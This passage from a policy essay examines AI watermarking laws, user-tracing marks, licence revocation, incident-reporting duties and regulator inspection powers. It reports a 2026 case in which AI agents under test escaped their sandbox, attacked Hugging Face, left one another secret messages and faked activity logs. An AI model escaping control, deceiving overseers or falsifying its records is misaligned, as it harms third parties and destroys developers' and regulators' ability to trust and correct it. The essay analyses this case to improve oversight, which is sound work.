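One simple way to add an account number to the scheme above is to assign each of its bits to certain positions in the text. At those positions, the model favours the green list if the bit is 1 and the red list if it is 0. With 50 tokens for each bit, a 32-bit number needs 1,600 tokens, perhaps three pages. If the model follows the favoured list 70% of the time, the detector still has about a 5% chance of misreading at least one bit, and a single wrong bit gives the number of a different account. The provider can reduce the risk of identifying the wrong account by adding error-correcting bits and leaving most numbers unused, so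 that a misread number usually matches no account.

*SAEMark* (2025) embeds a message by having the model write several candidate answers, from which the software keeps one whose features match the message. This needs no access to the model's internal scores. The paper treats a user identifier as one possible message, and anyone with the key can read it. The paper does not claim that the mark resists forgery by someone who knows the key, so someone who stole the key might be able to produce a text that seemed to come from a particular person.

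An older example is the pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots on one Xerox model and found the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The dots identify only the machine, so an investigator who wants to find the person also needs a record of who bought the printer, or an office log of who printed what.

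An AI provider can identify a customer more easily than a printer company can, because it assigned the account number and usually knows the customer's e-mail address and payment details. If it also holds the watermark key, it can trace an anonymous pamphlet to a name without asking anyone else. The police would only need to order the provider to do this, which is compelled assistance, and the pamphlet's author would not notice.

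A thief with the key but not the account table would see only numbers, but the same number in two texts would show that they came from one account. If a dissident had signed one of the texts, the thief could attribute the other to the dissident as well. A thief with both the key and the table could identify every user whose marked work had become public.

User marks, unlike chip switches, create an archive that a stolen key can open. An author can't recall copies of a pamphlet, so someone who steals the key and the table linking numbers to accounts in 2030 could trace text written in 2026. The provider can prevent this by using a new number for each session and deleting its link to the account after, say, 30 days. A law that required companies to use user marks and keep the table would remove that protection. It wouldn't give officials access to a model or to anyone's conversations, so it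 would not be exceptional access even in the wide sense. But it would create a permanent store of secrets about millions of people, which is much of what cryptographers disliked about escrow.

### When users combine their copies

Recent experiments suggest that user marks can also identify the wrong person. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) examines recordings in which each customer's copy carries a different mark, so that the owner can trace a leak. Two customers can average the sound waves of their copies, sample by sample, without knowing anything about the watermark.

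Across the five systems tested, averaging two customers' copies could severely compromise tracing with little damage to the sound. Sometimes the decoded number belonged to neither customer. Attackers who weighted the copies according to the numbers inside them could also steer the result towards an uninvolved customer. A record company might therefore be unable to trace a leak, and if a prosecutor relied on the watermark, an innocent customer might have to explain why it pointed to them.

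The attack depends on several people having the same content, so it doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, which seldom give two users an identical essay.

Marks in the model itself have worked better. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a way to give each company that licenses a model a copy with its own mark in the weights. In the paper's tests, when licensees averaged their copies together, the developer could identify at least one member of groups of up to 100 and every member of groups of up to 64. As the developer gains customers, it must enlarge the part of the model that holds the marks. These marks identify businesses that signed a contract rather than people who type prompts, so they raise few of the worries about anonymous speech.

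### What the marking laws require

By December 2026, California, the European Union and China all required hidden marks in AI output, but none required providers to deposit a detection key with the state.

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that must carry a hidden mark | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video, audio and text, in the file's metadata |
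| Who must have a detector | The provider or a third party, for free public use | Article 50 does not specify | Online platforms must check the metadata |
| Whether an authority automatically receives user identities | No | No | No, though companies must keep some records |

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and SB 1000, which came into force on 30 September, rewrote much of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 extended the Act from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative AI system that the public can use in California. The Act's hidden disclosure must give, directly or through a link to a permanent website, the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, whether the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier.

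The provider must offer a free "disclosure verification tool", but may now rely on someone else's tool. It may also set reasonable limits to prevent malicious use, which could include limits on repeated attempts to remove a mark. The tool must not reveal personal information in the content unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. The provider may keep or share personal information about the tool's users, or from what they upload, only as far as compliance strictly requires. If the provider follows these rules, they address much of the journalist's worry.

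Becker's office promised in a press release (EIN Presswire, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026) that consumers would learn where content came from and, "in many cases, who created it". That is misleading if "who" means a person, because the only name the Act requires is the provider's.

The Act does not require the unique identifier to contain a user number, but a provider could record which account produced each item and look it up later. The limits on personal information apply to the verification tool and access to the service, and Morrison Foerster mentions no ban on such a log. The original Act barred the tool from displaying data about a device or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The new wording refers to personal information instead, which less clearly includes a random-looking number. A better rule would ban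 using the identifier to find an account without a court order, or require providers to delete the record linking the two after a short time.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also detect and display provenance data. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), does not require them to keep or display personal information. It applies only to marks that follow widely adopted standards, so a platform won't need any provider's secret key. Platforms must not knowingly strip the data from what users upload, as far as technically feasible.

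In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. People who publish deepfakes must also label them visibly. The same rule applies to people who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

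Article 50 does not specify who must hold the detector, and it gives no authority a key or a list of users. The Commission published the details in a code of practice on 10 June. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Under a December 2025 draft, providers were to offer a free detector or a website where people could check content. The chairs of the group that worked on the marking rules have described them as aligned with California's. That is fair for pictures and sound, but California's Act does not require anyone to mark text. Watermarks are weakest in text, and a user number in the watermark might expose a dissident.

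China's rules come closest to identifying people, although the mark itself does not have to identify anyone. Four Chinese agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require visible labels in many cases, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label, warn viewers when they find one, and add their own code and content number.

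Other Chinese rules require online services to verify users' real identities before they can publish. An official with an anonymous video could therefore read the provider's code and content number, ask the provider which account matched, and obtain a verified name if the provider had kept a record linking the number to the account. California's law, by contrast, bars a provider from requiring more personal information for access to its system than is strictly necessary to comply.

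The measures also let a user request output without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. They direct providers to share labelling information to help prevent and fight crime, without defining how much that covers. Companies hold the records and Chinese officials can demand them, so officials do not need a watermark key for any of this.

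### Revoking a licence

California's original Act also required providers to revoke licences in some cases, a duty that sounds like a remote switch. A provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the system remain able to add hidden disclosures. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that a provider that learned a licensee had disabled this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

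SB 1000 replaced this duty with a requirement that a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the marking rules either revoke the license or send the licensee a notice within 72 hours. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and offering it, including any copies, and must tell the provider which it did. If the licensee reports that it has done neither, or doesn't report at all, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. The provider does not have to monitor its licensees.

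Revocation is a legal power. Suppose a design studio licenses and downloads an image model, then removes the code that adds the watermarks. The provider can end the studio's right to use the model by sending a letter, but the model will keep running on the studio's computers. The provider can sue and the Attorney General can investigate, but revocation gives neither of them access to those computers. Someone who broke into the provider's email could send a false notice, but the studio could check it by phoning the provider.

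If the studio used the model through the provider's own service, the provider could immediately end the studio's access by closing its account, but the Act did not create that power.

If a future legislature wanted licence revocation to stop downloaded copies from running, it would have to require a licence check that users could not remove. That requirement would carry the same dangers as the March version of SB 1047.

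## Reporting duties and inspection by regulators

A reporting duty requires a company to disclose specified facts to an authority or the public. The company gathers and sends the facts itself, so officials do not need access to its systems. In an inspection, officials or outside experts examine a model themselves. Whether this amounts to exceptional access depends largely on whether they are let in for one evaluation or hold a login that the company cannot cancel.

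The federal reporting rule for large training runs ended when President Biden's 2023 executive order was revoked, so the main American reporting duties now come from state law.

### How a report travels in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

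A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity unit, links to a confidential portal where companies and members of the public file reports. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

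The office must review every report from a developer. The office or the Attorney General may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Nobody can obtain a report through a public records request. From January 2027, the office must send legislators and the governor an annual summary that names no companies.

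Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally. Earlier drafts would have made companies publish these assessments, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Legislature. Now only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which the clause on forwarding reports doesn't mention.

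The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, seeking up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had earlier considered $10 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but face no stated penalty if they don't, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The law might have been expected to cover such a case, but Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative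 hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

A draft from July 2025, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have covered more:

| Critical safety incident in the enacted law | What the July 2025 draft covered | Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify under the enacted law? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | The same acts, without any need for harm | No |
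| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The same, with a different threshold for catastrophe | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Financial and property damage also counted | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same deception, without any need to show greater risk | Disputed |

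Under the enacted text, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

Only the clause on deception could have applied to OpenAI. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone or had simply used every available means to finish the task. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deception, but Snow had given the state's view before METR's report came out.

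Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. This is arguable, because the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. These agents did both, though the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

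Their broader criticism is persuasive. To decide whether to report an incident, a developer must first know whether it involved deception and what it implies about future risk, yet reports are supposed to help officials find such things out. The critics would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure.

In November a panel advising California Governor Newsom recommended requiring reports of more kinds of incidents and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline would not have helped in the Hugging Face case unless the definition of a reportable incident had also changed.

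### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so both laws have the same gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Illinois adds annual audits, which let someone outside the company compare its public promises with its records. California's Assembly committee had proposed annual audits from 2030, but SB 53 as enacted only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

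The EU rules call for much more information. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets the timetable, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises as a first report within 2 to 15 days (depending on severity), updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Companies that sign the code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and the root cause.

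The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. This covers a case that California's law leaves out, and it fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than that law does. A company that hasn't signed the code must still satisfy Article 55, but has more room to argue about what "undue delay" means.

### What officials and thieves gain

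A reporting duty tells officials what the company chooses to write, within the limits of the law. They cannot use the report to stop or alter the model. The company can refuse to report and risk a penalty, or dispute whether an incident must be reported. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a short report can be accurate and still omit most of the important information.

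The company also hands over no password or key, so the duty creates no exceptional access, even in the wide sense. The same is true of reports about diverted chips under the proposed Chip Security Act. Of the objections to key escrow, only the one about concentrated secrets applies with much force, because an office that collects reports from every leading developer holds information that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want.

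A thief who copied an incident report might learn how an agent had evaded a company's monitoring. If the company reports on day 15 but needs two months to fix the weakness, the thief has about six weeks to exploit it. California's legislators made reports confidential, finding that publication "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Summaries of internal risk assessments are also sensitive because they may describe models that competitors don't know exist.

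A stolen escrowed key is more dangerous than a stolen report, because a thief can use the key directly to read old recordings. To exploit the weakness described in a report, the thief still has to break into the company's system, and the company may already have fixed it.

More detailed reports would also do more damage if stolen. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to learn how the sandbox worked, what instructions the agents received, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether any harm was continuing. Regulators have good reasons to ask for this information, but it could also help an attacker plan a similar escape. California's current reports contain so little that their theft might do limited damage, but this also makes them less useful to regulators.

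Sharing reports adds to the risk because each recipient has another copy to protect. But Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency without the expertise or authority to act on them. They want states to share more with federal officials, and they point out that Article 78(5) of the EU Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Governments can reduce the risk by sharing a short warning first and sending the technical details only to officials who need them.

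Article 78 also requires EU authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect internal-use reports from unauthorised access, but sets no deadline for deleting them. Adding one would be a simple improvement. For published documents, SB 53 already leaves the most sensitive material with the company, which may redact the public version but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

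### Requests and evaluations under the EU AI Act

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose and governments check. But SB 53's reporting provisions give the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand further records or test a model. The Attorney General can investigate under other laws, and did so after the Hugging Face attack. The EU's powers of inspection are in the AI Act itself.

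Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Although the Commission chooses the questions, this is still a form of reporting, because the provider answers them without giving officials access to its systems.

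Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

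For such an evaluation, the Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to a model and receive answers. It may also request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, although a broad reading of that phrase might include them.

API access and source code access carry very different risks. With API access, the provider can create an account for the evaluators, limit its permissions, record each request and close it when the tests end. A thief who stole the account's password could use the model until the provider noticed, and might get a more dangerous version than the public one, because evaluators often need to test a model without its usual safeguards. Revoking access to source code may come too late, because a thief could already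 have copied the code. A provider could let evaluators read the code on a machine in its own offices, but the article doesn't guarantee this.

The provider can refuse, but it risks a much larger fine than in California. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but few companies would want to rely on that.

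Access for one evaluation is not exceptional access, because the provider has to receive a request, read it and open the account. A law that required every provider to keep an account permanently open for the Commission would create exceptional access, because officials could look whenever they liked without telling the provider why. The provider could not contest each use, just as the owner of a Clipper telephone could not. A thief could also steal credentials that would stay useful for years, perhaps one for every major model in Europe.

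Article 92 of the EU AI Act fits separate evaluations better than continuous monitoring, since each request for access must give reasons and set a deadline for the provider to grant it. But the article sets no limit on how long an evaluation may last or how often the Commission may repeat one. The Act leaves detailed conditions to implementing rules, which could settle when evaluators' accounts must close. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show which approach it will take.

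### From a finding to an order

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider, after an evaluation, to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It does this by legal order and gets no technical means of shutting off the model itself.

California is considering a similar step. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53, as enacted, contains neither that power nor the shutdown disclosure that legislators once considered. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift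 the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

That would be compelled assistance with better safeguards than the June directive against Anthropic, which gave no specific details of the danger. The developer would still carry out the shutdown, so someone who broke into the state's computers would find no shutdown key. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a more cautious version that Anthropic had suggested in October. An independent assessor would first confirm the risk, and the Attorney General would then ask a court to suspend the model. Going to court first protects the developer better, but it may be too slow if agents are already attacking other companies.

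### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts may also work within a company for months rather than visit for a single evaluation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accept embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. These commitments were voluntary, so a company that broke one might be embarrassed but would not violate any legal requirement to host evaluators.

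In submissions to California the following month, the companies described the access they thought evaluators should have. According to iXBT, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators should see developers' most powerful models and internal information, and be paid from a state-run fund. OpenAI wanted to separate technical evaluation from auditing. Technical experts would examine a model and its safeguards when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use, while auditors would check each year whether the company had followed its published rules and legal duties.

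OpenAI's distinction is useful for security as well as administration, because only technical evaluators need a login to the model. An auditor checking whether a company held a promised safety review can read the minutes and interview the staff, and probably doesn't need a login.

California has started to build the institutions for such work. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to new legislation that sets up certification for independent verification organisations and regulates AI auditors. Those laws determine who is qualified to assess a model but do not require developers to admit them. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the September order asked officials to consider requiring developers to embed a verification organisation on site. The vetoed SB 1047 also included outside safety audits, according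 to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The November recommendations went further, calling for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Verifiers would have "sufficient access" to models and give regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes a law, so embedded evaluators were still not mandatory in California in December 2026.

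### How deep the access should go

When a company sets the terms of an outside investigation, it can limit what the investigators examine, as happened after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired them.

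They still found a lot, including the faked logs. But a regulator who relied on their report would not learn whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings, which may be the most important question for preventing another attack. The faked logs also show that even an honest company can report something false if its own agents have altered the records.

Another argument for access is that the most capable models are often not yet public. Companies may run them internally with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in this test, so outsiders who test only the released product could miss the most dangerous system.

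Evaluators also need some independence from the companies they assess. METR's Rif Saurous told California legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reports. The November recommendations would let the state license auditors, revoke their licences and perhaps assign their work. That would reduce the pressure without giving auditors more access to the models. The experts may still know one another well. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic, another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI.

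The security case against deep access is that each evaluator is another person an intruder can deceive, bribe or hack. An organisation that assesses several developers may hold secrets about all of them, and a small nonprofit may find it harder than a large AI company to resist a foreign intelligence service. Administrator rights would make the risk much greater, because a thief who obtained them might copy or alter a model rather than just ask it questions. Unredacted findings also add to the sensitive information the regulator holds.

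These dangers are reasons to limit the access, but not to let the company choose what outsiders may ask. Evaluators could work on the company's machines, with accounts that expire and cannot export weights. They could choose which logs and tests to examine without warning the company, making it harder for the company to show them only what it wants them to see. Storing a second copy of the logs where neither the agents nor ordinary staff can change them would also help. Employees can provide a further check, since SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers to the Attorney General. The legislature removed contractors from that protection, and the November panel recommended covering them again.

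If California makes embedded evaluators compulsory, whether the law creates exceptional access will depend on its rules for their accounts. The law could let evaluators work in the building all year but require a written request for each examination, and the company would open an account for the examination and close it afterwards. The company could object to an improper request but would face a penalty for obstructing a proper one. If the law instead gave evaluators a permanent login that the company could not suspend, even after the login was stolen, it would create exceptional access in the wide sense. With read-only rights, a thief could only view information, but that might still include the details of every unreleased model the company was testing.
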